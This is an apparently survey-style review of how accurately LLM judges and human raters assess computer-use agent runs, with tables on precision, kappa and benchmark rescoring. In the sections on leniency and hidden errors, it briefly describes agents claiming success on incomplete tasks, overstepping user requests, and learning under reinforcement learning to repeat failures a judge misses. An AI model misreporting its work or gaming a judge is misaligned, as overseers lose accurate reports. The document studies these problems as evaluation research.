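Training a model specifically to judge trajectories did not guarantee accuracy. SE-WSM-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned for this task, accepted only 20% of the true successes and was right on 55% of runs overall. The team blamed its narrow training data, which consisted of 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, labeled by GPT-4o.

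*CUARewardBench* also tested an ensemble that ran GLM-4.5V with both prompts and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with one, and gave a verdict only when all three results agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejected runs were real failures. But the published rates imply that the ensemble returned no verdict on about a third of the trajectories. If those were the harder runs, as seems likely, a training set built from the rest would contain too many easy tasks. The paper does not test the ensemble in a training run.

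Of 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V, the team attributed 19 to faulty reasoning and 16 to misread screens. In one misreading, the agent had struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge failed to detect the omission. Another eight errors came from gaps in the judge's knowledge of the software. In one of these, a user had asked for larger text, the agent magnified the whole screen, and the judge did not distinguish between Ubuntu's separate settings for the two. The team traced only one error to evidence that the screenshots could not show, although it had chosen fairly short tasks.

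### Testing the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which they published alongside it in April 2026. Both of the benchmark's collections consist of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled the 140 runs on WebTailBench that the verifier's designer had used to develop it. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark for which Xue and colleagues built WebJudge. The outcome verdicts compare as follows:

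| Judge and model | Kappa, development set | False-positive rate | Successes missed | Kappa, Browserbase set | False-positive rate | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
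| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa and the lowest false-positive rate on both sets, but it missed about a third of the true successes. That is often acceptable when selecting training data, but a benchmark that used the verifier for scoring would understate a strong agent's success rate.

These figures rest on few runs. The published rates imply about 60 failures in the development set, and the designer could study every one. Even if the verifier rejected all of 60 new failures, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. The Browserbase set had only about 17 successes, of which the verifier missed roughly five. Because successes were so rare, the verifier's precision was only about 60% despite a false-positive rate of 8%. It accepted about 12 successes and seven failures. WebJudge on o4-mini accepted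 15 successes and about 36 failures, so its precision was about 30%.

The labels behind the Browserbase figures also favour the Universal Verifier. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then read the verdict and its reasoning and could revise their labels. The table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier missed 62% of the successes and its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 among the annotators at that stage.

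Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had reported a failure. At least some of these changes were real corrections. In one task the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent applied the right filters but chose a car that was not the cheapest on the page, which the annotator noticed only after reading the verifier's report. But people may also defer to a detailed argument, and the annotators were not shown WebJudge's reasoning. The true kappa probably lies between 0.39 and 0.58. The older judges' figures on this set are a little too low, because the revision turned some runs that they had accepted into failures.

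Giving the older judges a newer model helped only modestly. With GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4o, the WebVoyager judge improved on both sets but stayed well behind the Universal Verifier. WebJudge improved slightly on the Browserbase set but got worse on the development set. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design.

Another of their experiments partly supports this. They ran the Universal Verifier on the development set with older models. With GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, against 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge on the same model. With o4-mini, it was 0.59, against 0.44 for WebJudge. So the design does improve agreement. But the false-positive rate was 36% with GPT-4o and 15% with o4-mini, and it fell to zero only with GPT-5.2. All three designs rejected more runs with GPT-5.2, so much of the near-zero rate comes from that model being stricter.

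The WebVoyager judge's kappa fell from 0.70 in 2024 to 0.13 on the Browserbase set, and the rarity of successes explains only part of the drop. With the same error rates and equal numbers of successes and failures, kappa would still have been only about 0.3, so the judge also performed worse on these runs. The agent, the tasks, the raters and the judge's own model had all changed since 2024, and the comparison can't show which change mattered most. The drop suggests that a judge's agreement with people on one agent's runs may not carry over to another's.

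### Twenty-seven judges on four platforms

The largest of these tests is *OSReward*, from July 2026. Sun and colleagues collected new runs on live websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, using agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions and kept roughly 800 after checking one another's work. Software discarded runs that had failed for technical reasons, such as frozen machines. That left 1,128 runs to label, and reviewers removed 109 more for quality problems. Of the remaining 1,019, 440 are successes and 579 are failures, and some are 100 steps long.

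All 27 judges were general-purpose models and followed the same five-screenshot protocol. Sun and colleagues did not test specialised systems such as the Universal Verifier, because these require their own inputs. The table below shows seven of the judges. Precision is calculated from the two recalls, assuming a weak agent that succeeds on 20% of its tasks.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Precision if 20% of runs succeed |
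|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open weights) | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (open weights) | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had the highest accuracy, but it judged only about two more trajectories correctly than GPT-5.5. Its predecessor Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher balanced accuracy. Newer models are clearly better judges than GPT-4o, which many of the earlier studies used. Still, no judge reached 90% accuracy, which Sun and colleagues describe as a common working standard for training.

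GPT-5.2 ranked fifteenth of 27 in accuracy but had the highest precision, because it accepted few failures as successes. Someone who has plenty of runs and wants a clean training set might reasonably choose it over Opus 4.8. It would be a bad choice for measuring a strong agent, since it rejects more than a quarter of the real successes.

The strong judges are also expensive. One pass over the full set with GPT-5.5 cost about $45. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 examples that several strong judges had labelled with high agreement. It reached 86.1% accuracy at an estimated $1.36 per pass. Before training, the model accepted 98.9% of the successes but rejected only 59.9% of the failures. After training, both figures were about 86%. Training can therefore remove most of a small model's leniency, though in this case it also made the judge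 wrongly reject noticeably more successes.

### How widespread leniency is

Of the 27 judges, 23 had higher recall on successes than on failures. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of this imbalance arose because the runs included more failures than successes. A judge with equal error rates on both would have produced a ratio of 1.3 to one.

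In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. This can't have been GPT-5.2's leading error, although Sun and colleagues say it was every judge's. GPT-5.2's recalls imply about 119 wrongly rejected successes and only 45 wrongly accepted failures. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejected successes at a higher rate than they accepted failures. Many general models are thus lenient, but some are strict, and the prompt can make the same model more lenient or stricter, as GLM-4.5V showed.

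A judge's measured false-positive rate also depends on which failures it is tested on. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 31% of the failures in Sun and colleagues' collection. In Lù and colleagues' collection, by the calculation above, the GPT-4o judge accepted only about 13% of failures and rejected 17% of successes, so by those rates it was not lenient. But most of the failures there were runs in which the agent ran out of steps, which are easy to recognise. If the judge rejected all of those, it must have accepted about 45% of the failures in which the agent stopped by itself. A stronger agent runs out of steps less often, so a larger share of its failures is likely to be of the kind that judges miss. The false-positive rate could then rise without any change in the judge.

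How judges come to trust an agent's account of its own work is a matter for experiments that change what the judge reads.

### Errors that human labels do not reveal

Human labels can contain the same mistakes as the judge's verdicts. Sun and colleagues' annotators labelled runs from a replay of the screenshots, actions and reasoning. If a document looks right on the screen but the agent never saved it, the annotators and the judge may both call the run a success, and the judge's mistake will count as a correct verdict. Lù and colleagues reduced this risk by letting their annotators open the website. Generally, though, only checking the files or settings can show how often annotators and judges make the same mistake.

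Annotators also have to decide what counts as success. In Sun and colleagues' study, annotators and judges both had to mark a correct answer as a failure if it came from memory. Using the same rules for both makes the test fair, but a judge that scores 90% under those rules may do worse for a user with different expectations.

Finally, all of these trajectories came from agents that could not have adapted to the judge under test. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts and repeats whatever the judge accepts. If the judge tends to miss one kind of failure, that failure can become more common during training. Failure recall measured on stored runs therefore applies to the start of training and may not hold later.

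### Judgements finer than success or failure

Judges do worse when they have to assess more than the outcome. Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent had taken needless actions that could cause side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported such actions, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Side effects were rare, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false reports than true ones. Reports that the agent had got stuck in a loop were far more reliable, with a precision of 78% to 93% depending on the input.

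Single steps are harder to judge than whole runs. The Youtu-Agent Team labelled 346 important steps in its desktop trajectories as helpful or harmful, choosing harmful ones that looked reasonable. GLM-4.5V, again the best model, judged 68% of them correctly, compared with 82% of whole trajectories. For the 68% result, the prompt included the run only up to the step being judged, so the model couldn't use later events to recognise a mistake. When the prompt included the whole run, the model accepted fewer harmful steps but also rejected more helpful ones, and accuracy was about the same.

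The 440 successful runs in *OSReward* also have grades for efficiency and for alignment, meaning whether the agent stayed within what the user asked for. A judge that gave every run the same grade would score 50% on the study's measure. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 63.5%, with 68.2% on efficiency and 58.7% on alignment. Judges tended to give the top alignment grade almost regardless of what the agent had done. People gave that grade to 380 of the 439 runs with an alignment label, so a judge that always gave it would agree with them on most runs but miss all 59 in which the agent overstepped.

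## How far human raters agree with each other

The error rates in the previous section treat human labels as correct, but people who read the same trajectory often disagree about whether it succeeded. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's WebArena runs, about 100 of their 1,302 trajectories, and the two sets of success labels matched 89.3% of the time. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 smartphone runs, with two to four people per run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. Agreement was lower in two other collections:

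| Study | What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Outcome | 89.3% | about 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Outcome | 88.4% | about 0.77 |
| Sun and colleagues | Outcome | 83.3% | about 0.66 |
| Rosset and colleagues, before seeing the judge's report | Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues, after seeing it | Outcome | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Rosset and colleagues, before | Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
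| Rosset and colleagues, after | Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Rosset and colleagues, before | Process, score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

The kappas marked "about" are estimates from the published agreement and the share of successes.

### Why a percentage and a kappa can differ

Kappa measures how far agreement rises above the level expected by chance, as a share of the distance from that level to perfect agreement. The chance level depends on how common success is. In the Rosset study, agreement on the outcome rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after the annotators read the judge's report, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The published figures imply that the annotators at first called about 39% of the runs successful, so they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. After reading the report, they called about 25% successful, which raised chance agreement to 63%.

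*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) compares a judge with human reviewers on 100 tasks. On the Chrome browser tasks, the judge and the reviewers both called every run a failure. They agreed completely, but kappa was undefined because chance alone would also have given complete agreement.

So part of the gap between 89.3% and 0.57 comes from the choice of measure. The rest comes from annotators disagreeing more often in the Rosset study, on about one run in five, compared with about one in nine in the Lù study. Lù's annotators were specialists and could open the websites, which probably helped them agree.

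Agreement on process labels was even lower. The annotators' process scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.21 on average. With a pass mark of 0.8, scores of 0.75 and 0.85 count as a disagreement even though the two annotators judged the run similarly.

Narrower questions about an agent's conduct can produce much better agreement. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people decided whether single actions served the user's task and, if not, which of three kinds of misalignment they showed. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. An experienced annotator had first removed uninformative steps such as clicks on empty space. *LocalLSTC* (2026) reports a kappa for each of seven labels, from 0.79 for looping to 0.47 for a catch-all "other" category.

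### Three readers and a senior review

Sun and colleagues used the most elaborate procedure, which took about 800 hours. Their six annotators were computer-science graduate students who had tried out the applications beforehand. For each run, three of them independently replayed it and had to explain their verdicts in writing. All three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and agreed on a label for each through discussion instead of a vote.

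The 83.3% agreement between pairs follows from the 75%. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the figure is 75% + 25%/3. The paper's appendix also gives a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, a measure that corrects for chance much as kappa does. With 83.3% agreement on yes-or-no labels, an ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67, so the calibration must have raised it considerably. The table's estimate of 0.66 is fairer to compare with other studies.

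This agreement is lower than in the Lù and Wang studies, even though the annotators had removed ambiguous instructions before any agent attempted them. Some of the disagreement probably came from the length of the runs, which could reach 100 steps.

The review also discarded 109 runs with quality problems. If most of these were disputed, the remaining set is somewhat easier to judge than the original. Reviewers later rechecked 373 candidates for the hard subset and found that 18, nearly 5%, had the wrong label. Some labels can therefore still be wrong after three readers and a review, at least among difficult runs.

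### Changing a label after reading the judge's report

The annotators Browserbase hired for CUAVerifierBench practised on 10 runs with known labels, then worked in two stages. In the first stage, at least two people per run read the instruction, the trajectory and the Universal Verifier's rubric without its scores, then judged the outcome and scored the process. In the second stage, they read the verifier's report and could revise their labels. The majority decided the outcome label, and a third person broke ties.

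Even in the first stage, the annotators were not fully independent of the judge, because they worked from its list of requirements. If the list left out a requirement, they were more likely to overlook it too.

In the second stage, annotators changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6% of the total), nearly all from success to failure. These changes lowered the agent's measured success rate from 28% to 16%, although its behaviour had not changed. The published rates imply a drop from about 30 successful runs to about 17, out of 106.

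Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier found failures that people missed. The direction in which people changed their ratings is weak evidence for this. The verifier had rejected many runs that people accepted and accepted few that they rejected, so most of its disagreements could only change people's ratings from success to failure.

The individual cases are better evidence. In one, a user wanted weekly house cleaning. The agent set a weekly filter on one website but recommended a cleaner from another source, and nothing showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The annotator saw the filter and assumed the agent had met the requirement. Anyone can check the verifier's objection against the screenshots.

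Deference could explain some of the other changes. Accepting a detailed report takes less effort than defending an earlier answer, and only one of the 34 changes went against the verifier. But the published rates imply that the annotators kept roughly 20 success judgements that the verifier had rejected, compared with the 31 they changed. Two people who had read the same report also still often disagreed with each other, and the number of disputed runs fell only from 22 to 18.

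Some annotators may instead have adopted the verifier's standard. One had accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS pickup point because the services sounded normal for UPS. The verifier's report led the annotator to recheck the screenshots, none of which showed those services. The list may well have been correct, but the annotator had changed their view of whether a plausible but unsupported claim should pass.

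An experiment in which some of the reports argue for the wrong verdict could distinguish between these explanations. If annotators often gave up correct labels after reading those reports, deference would be a serious problem.

### A second opinion on 30 successes

Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-examine 30 runs that Lù's annotators had labelled successful, chosen at random from those the agent had ended within its step limit. The expert rejected 8. Rosset and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of runs labelled successful that the expert rejected, so the labels had a precision of 73% by the expert's standard.

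A second annotator from Lù's own team would also have rejected some of these runs. On the WebArena runs with two labels, the annotators disagreed 10.7% of the time, and the agent succeeded on about 42% of tasks. If the disagreements went each way equally often, a second annotator would reject about 13% of the first one's successes, or four in 30. The expert rejected twice as many. But with only 30 runs, the expert's long-run rejection rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, so the expert might be only slightly stricter than a second annotator.

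Any excess could reflect missed errors or a stricter standard, since the expert followed Microsoft's guidelines for judging outcomes. The paper shows one of the eight cases. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot of a spring mattress. This looks like a missed detail, but it is little evidence about the other seven cases. The expert also reviewed only successes, so could not find any runs that Lù's annotators had wrongly rejected.

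### When the instruction does not settle the matter

Two careful raters can disagree even when neither has missed anything. Rosset and colleagues would generally accept an OpenTable booking for a user who asked for Resy, but they also count it as an error if the agent switches from the requested platform without telling the user. The two rules are compatible if Resy was unavailable and the agent reported the change. If the agent never tried Resy, one rater may focus on the booking and another on the ignored instruction.

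Rounding a price from $5.95 to $6 is harmless if the user wants a rough idea of the cost, but it matters if they are filling in an expense claim or comparing the item with one at $5.99. If the instruction doesn't include the purpose, the rater has to assume one.

A run is harder to label when the agent gives a correct answer it never verified. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure. The Rosset standard seems to favour accepting the run because the user has the right answer, although its rules on evidence penalise claims with no basis. Rejecting the run makes sense for training, because rewarding lucky guesses teaches an agent to guess. But a benchmark that rejects such runs no longer measures only whether users got what they asked for. The same run could reasonably be labelled a failure in a training set and a success in a benchmark of usefulness.

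*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people disagree more about when to call a tie than about which run is better. Raters recruited online compared two agents' attempts at each of 25 tasks and chose one agent or a tie. They agreed 57.6% of the time, and 83% of the time once the researchers removed the ties. Removing ties would raise agreement somewhat anyway, because ties are often close calls and two options are easier to match on than three. The raters also spent only 57 seconds per task on average, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

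Written guidelines can settle many ambiguous cases in advance, so high agreement may show only that the raters applied the same rules.

### What it means for a judge to match human agreement

Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Its kappa is 0.58 against the revised labels, close to the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57, but 0.39 against the original labels. The human figure is also uncertain, because with 103 runs the 95% interval around 0.57 is roughly 0.41 to 0.73.

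A judge also has an advantage if it is compared with the raters' combined label while the raters are compared with each other. Suppose three raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of runs. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, but their majority vote is wrong on only about 3% of runs. A judge that is wrong on 16% of runs would match that vote about 82% of the time, so it would appear as accurate as the raters despite making 60% more mistakes than any of them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the best judge matched the final labels 90.9% of the time, slightly more often than two annotators matched each other, but this doesn't show that it was more accurate than an annotator.

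Excluding disputed runs raises the judge's measured agreement with humans. In *Hippo* (2026), two reviewers checked 200 runs and agreed on 195. *Hippo* compared the judge with the reviewers only on the 194 runs where they agreed on a definite answer, and the judge matched them on 183 (94.3%).

A fairer test compares the judge with each person separately, on all the runs. *LocalLSTC* does this for 185 runs, with two annotators who had not seen the model's labels. The annotators agreed with each other on whether any of the seven labels applied, with a kappa of 0.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agreed less with each annotator, with kappas of about 0.63 and 0.64.

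A good result in such a test would show that a judge could replace one of the raters on similar runs without adding much disagreement. The result might not hold for other agents or tasks. According to Rosset and colleagues, the WebVoyager judge also matched human agreement in its original test, but it later did badly on their Browserbase runs.

A judge can agree with a human rater as often as another person does and still be more biased. Suppose two people disagree on 10 of 100 runs, and each accepts five that the other rejects, so they report the same success rate. A lenient judge could also disagree with one of them on 10 runs but accept all 10, and its success rate would be ten points higher than that person's.

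## Benchmarks that rely on a judge for their scores

Many recent benchmarks have no state checkers, so their published success rates come from a judge. Their builders usually have people label a sample of runs, report how often the judge agrees with those labels, and then use the judge to score every agent.

### How builders test their own judges

For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps around the messages, payments and travel plans of one fictional user. Their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads each run's screenshots, actions and final answer, and grades the run against a rubric of about eight criteria. Four annotators used the same rubrics to grade 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, with one annotator per run.

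*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work in Windows, most of which involves several programs. Qwen3-VL-Plus judges the final result and about five checkpoints per task, such as whether the right file is open. The researchers compared the judge with the consensus of two annotators, who independently graded runs on 100 tasks.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether web agents' answers rest on what the agents saw. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, puts each run in one of four classes: the task failed; the answer looks right, but the agent never saw the necessary evidence; the agent saw the evidence but made claims that go beyond it; or the answer is fully supported.

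*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides long desktop tasks into an average of nine subgoals, each of which depends on the earlier ones. For every step, the judge determines which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

| Benchmark | Judge | Human-labelled sample | What was judged | Agreement | Kappa |
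|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOSWorld | GPT-5.4 Mini | 128 runs | Success or failure | 89% | 0.77 |
| iOSWorld | GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,094 criteria | Each criterion | 86% | 0.69 |
| WindowsWorld | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 518 checkpoints | Each checkpoint | not given | 0.87 |
| WindowsWorld | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100 tasks | Final result | not given | 0.83 |
| EVIDENT | Qwen3-VL-235B | 126 runs | Four classes | 91.3% | 0.86 |
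| OSWorld-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 305 tasks | Completion of each subgoal | 94.1% | not given |

Even when a judge agrees with people on most of a sample, some published scores can be inaccurate. In the iOSWorld sample, the judge passed 50 runs and people passed 52. The overall success rate was nearly right because the judge's six wrong acceptances largely offset its eight wrong rejections. But the errors were unevenly spread across types of task. On the 26 runs that used a single app, all three errors were wrong acceptances, which raised the score by about 12 points. On the 58 runs that used several apps, all five were wrong rejections, which lowered the score by about nine points. The overall score is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type of task.

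The validated runs also can't be the runs that produced the published score. Opus 4.6's published success rate is 51.9%, or 69 of 133 tasks. Any 128 of those 133 runs would include at least 64 passes, but the judge passed only 50 of the 128 validated runs.

WindowsWorld includes 12 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by recognising that it can't complete them. The reported kappa comes from a sample of 100 feasible tasks, so it doesn't cover verdicts on the impossible ones.

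OSWorld-Pro's main score is stricter than the measure the researchers validated. An agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal, so one wrong verdict can change the result. If the judge were right on 94.1% of subgoals and its errors were independent, it would judge all nine subgoals correctly on only about 58% of tasks. The true figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the same runs. An independent human reviewer matched the reference labels on 95.6% of subgoals, so the judge is close to human performance on individual subgoals.

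The judge is much worse at deciding whether a subgoal is feasible. People marked about 15% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked 5%. This matters less for the main score, which uses human decisions about feasibility.

Long runs also limited the choice of judge. Wang and colleagues sent each run in a single request, which could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach about 500 MB. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about request size, image count or input length. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models worked, so the researchers couldn't compare their judge with one from another company. Judging the whole set with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting cost about $250. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $15 and was right on 91.2% of subgoals.

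On plain task success, EVIDENT's judge disagreed with people on only one of 126 runs. Most of its other disagreements concerned evidence, especially in images. The judge classed 27 runs by a Gemini agent as successful but lacking the necessary evidence. In a separate check, three people reviewed all 27, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. Nam and colleagues point out that this check can't show how many such runs the judge missed.

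### Choosing between two runs

Anupam and colleagues built BrowserArena, which uses human votes to compare pairs of agents. In 2025, they tested whether a judge could predict those votes by giving GPT-4o the records of both agents on 25 tasks and asking it to choose one or declare a tie. Its choice matched the original user's vote 68% of the time, and o4-mini's matched 58%.

These figures are much lower than those for judging success or failure, but the question is harder. There are three possible answers, and two agents may both succeed or both fail. The reference label is one user's preference, which other people may not share.

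Anupam and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that there is a sizeable gap between the models and people. When they showed the same 25 comparisons to new annotators, the majority choice matched the original vote 63.2% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did. With so few comparisons, GPT-4o's long-run agreement could be anywhere from about 47% to 85%. The result mostly shows that these votes are hard for both people and models to predict.

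### Why in-house figures tend to be higher

Builders' own tests of success judgements usually report higher agreement than independent tests. The clearest case is the WebVoyager judge, whose kappa was 0.70 in its original test and 0.13 on the Browserbase runs two years later. The kappas for WindowsWorld and EVIDENT, 0.83 and 0.86, are also higher than the range of about 0.53 to 0.78 between pairs of people judging outcomes in the studies described earlier.

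Better models explain only some of the difference. The best judge in Sun and colleagues' independent test was right on 89.7% of runs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79. However, EVIDENT's judge matched people on task success in over 99% of runs, while a newer and larger Qwen model was right on 85.8% of runs in Sun and colleagues' test.

One likely cause, for which there is some direct evidence, is that builders often validate a judge on a single agent. Jang and colleagues later had people label 32 runs from each of two other agents. The judge agreed with these labels on 75% of the Gemini 3 Flash runs and 81% of the GPT-5.4 Mini runs, compared with 89% for Opus. Kappa fell to 0.49 and 0.60, respectively. The samples are small, and the researchers partly attribute the drop to less careful calibration of the annotators, so the change of agent may not explain all of it.

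The other explanations are inferences, because none of these studies isolates their effects:

- **Criteria written in advance.** The judge and the annotators work from the same list, which removes many disagreements about what the user wanted. Concrete criteria seem to help most. In iOSWorld, the judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but was wrong on about 15% of those about the agent's report or answer.
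- **Narrower tasks.** The builders of iOSWorld created every app and all the data in it, and people checked that each task was possible. Live websites produce more ambiguous cases, although EVIDENT reports high agreement on live sites too.
- **Few deceptive failures.** About half of the failed runs by the leading agents in iOSWorld used up all 50 steps. These failures are probably easier to recognise than runs in which the agent stops and reports success.
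- **Small samples.** A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself make it too high. It can do so when builders try several versions of a judge and report the one that agrees best with the labels.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or makes no sense. Its judge, o4-mini, agreed with human labels on 93.75% of 48 runs, all from GPT-4.1. Three of the paper's authors supplied the labels. The judge's prompt included hints about the unwanted behaviour to look for in each task, and the researchers chose the input format that gave the highest agreement. The result supports using this judge on similar tasks, but it is little evidence of how well o4-mini would judge other agents or ordinary task success.

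### Whether judges favour their own family

A judge may be biased toward agents built on its own model, as He and colleagues' 2024 results suggested, or on another model from the same company. The newer studies mostly don't find this bias, although their tests are limited.

Jang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rescore runs by two GPT agents that their GPT judge had already scored. Gemini passed more runs than the GPT judge in all four comparisons, by an average of three percentage points. Gemini was not more lenient in general, since it passed 35.2% of the Opus runs and the GPT judge passed 39.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged its own runs strictly, passing 30.5% of them, while people passed about 41%.

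Human labels allow a more direct test of whether a judge favours its own model. The GPT-5.4 Mini judge passed two fewer runs than people did, both on the 32 labelled runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and on the 32 by Gemini. These results show no sign of favouritism, but a modest bias could easily go undetected in samples this small.

Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own runs a lower score than those of four Claude models. This doesn't rule out a preference for its own runs, because the judge could have raised its own score and still ended up below the Claude models. WindowsWorld has the same problem, since Qwen3-VL-Plus was both the judge and one of the agents. Its success rate with screenshots alone was under 1%, compared with 17% for Gemini 3 Flash, so any favouritism didn't give it a high score. Only a comparison with human labels for each agent could show whether Qwen3-VL-Plus's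 score was too generous.

### Replacing the judge on a published benchmark

Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs from three web benchmarks in their April 2026 paper. The runs came from two agents, Fara-7B and a GPT-5-based agent that works from screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements. Each of the six sets, one per agent and benchmark, contained between 276 and 599 runs.

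| Benchmark | Agent | Built-in judge | Universal Verifier, outcome | Universal Verifier, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 49.0% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 64.9% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 63.5% |

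Scoring the same runs with a different judge roughly halved Fara-7B's scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's built-in judge accepted 98% to 99% of the runs that the Universal Verifier accepted, plus many that the Universal Verifier rejected.

Fara-7B scored 39.6% on WebTailBench under both the built-in judge and the Universal Verifier's process score, but the two disagreed on about 24% of individual runs. Two judges can therefore produce the same success rate while accepting quite different runs, which would matter to anyone using them to select training data.

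The lower figures may be too low, because the Universal Verifier rejects about a third of real successes. Fara-7B's outcome score on WebTailBench rises from 23% to about 33% when corrected using the verifier's error rates for that agent and benchmark. The corrected score is between the two judges' figures, but it assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, which was measured on runs that the verifier's designer had used during development. If the real rate is 5%, the corrected score is about 29%.

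On Online-Mind2Web, the Browserbase annotators' original labels gave Fara-7B a success rate of about 28%, fairly close to the built-in judge's 32.2%. Their revised labels gave about 16%, almost the same as the verifier's 15.8%, so the labels don't show which judge is more accurate.

A newer or larger model can also make a score less accurate. Jang and colleagues had five other models judge the 128 Opus runs. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people slightly more often than the published judge, with a kappa of 0.79. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worst, at 0.51. It wrongly accepted only one failure but rejected 27 of the 52 successes, so it gave Opus a success rate of 20.3%, half the rate people gave it. Replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with the full-size model would therefore lower scores substantially even if the agents stayed the same.

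### Whether rankings survive

The GPT-5 agent stayed ahead of Fara-7B on all three benchmarks after rescoring. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because there were only two agents and the gaps between them were large. The size of the lead was less stable, growing from 16 to 33 points on WebVoyager and shrinking from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench.

Part of the larger lead on WebVoyager may come from the verifier. If the verifier missed 31% of the GPT-5 agent's successes and accepted 8% of its failures, it would accept at most 69% of the agent's runs, even if they had all succeeded, but it accepted 71%. It therefore probably misses a smaller share of successes by the GPT-5 agent than by Fara-7B, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

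Nam and colleagues used three judges to compare more agents. All three gave the commercial agents higher average scores than the open-weight ones, although the scores and the gaps varied between judges.

The definition of success can change how agents rank, even with the same judge. On EVIDENT's 70 English tasks, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second of six by task success, with 80.0% to GPT-5.4's 70.0%. When the judge also required the agent to have seen the necessary evidence and to make no unsupported claims, Claude fell to 35.7%, and both GPT-5.4 (51.4%) and the open-weight agent MolmoWeb-8B (45.7%) overtook it. On the 150 Korean tasks, all six agents ranked in the same order under both definitions.

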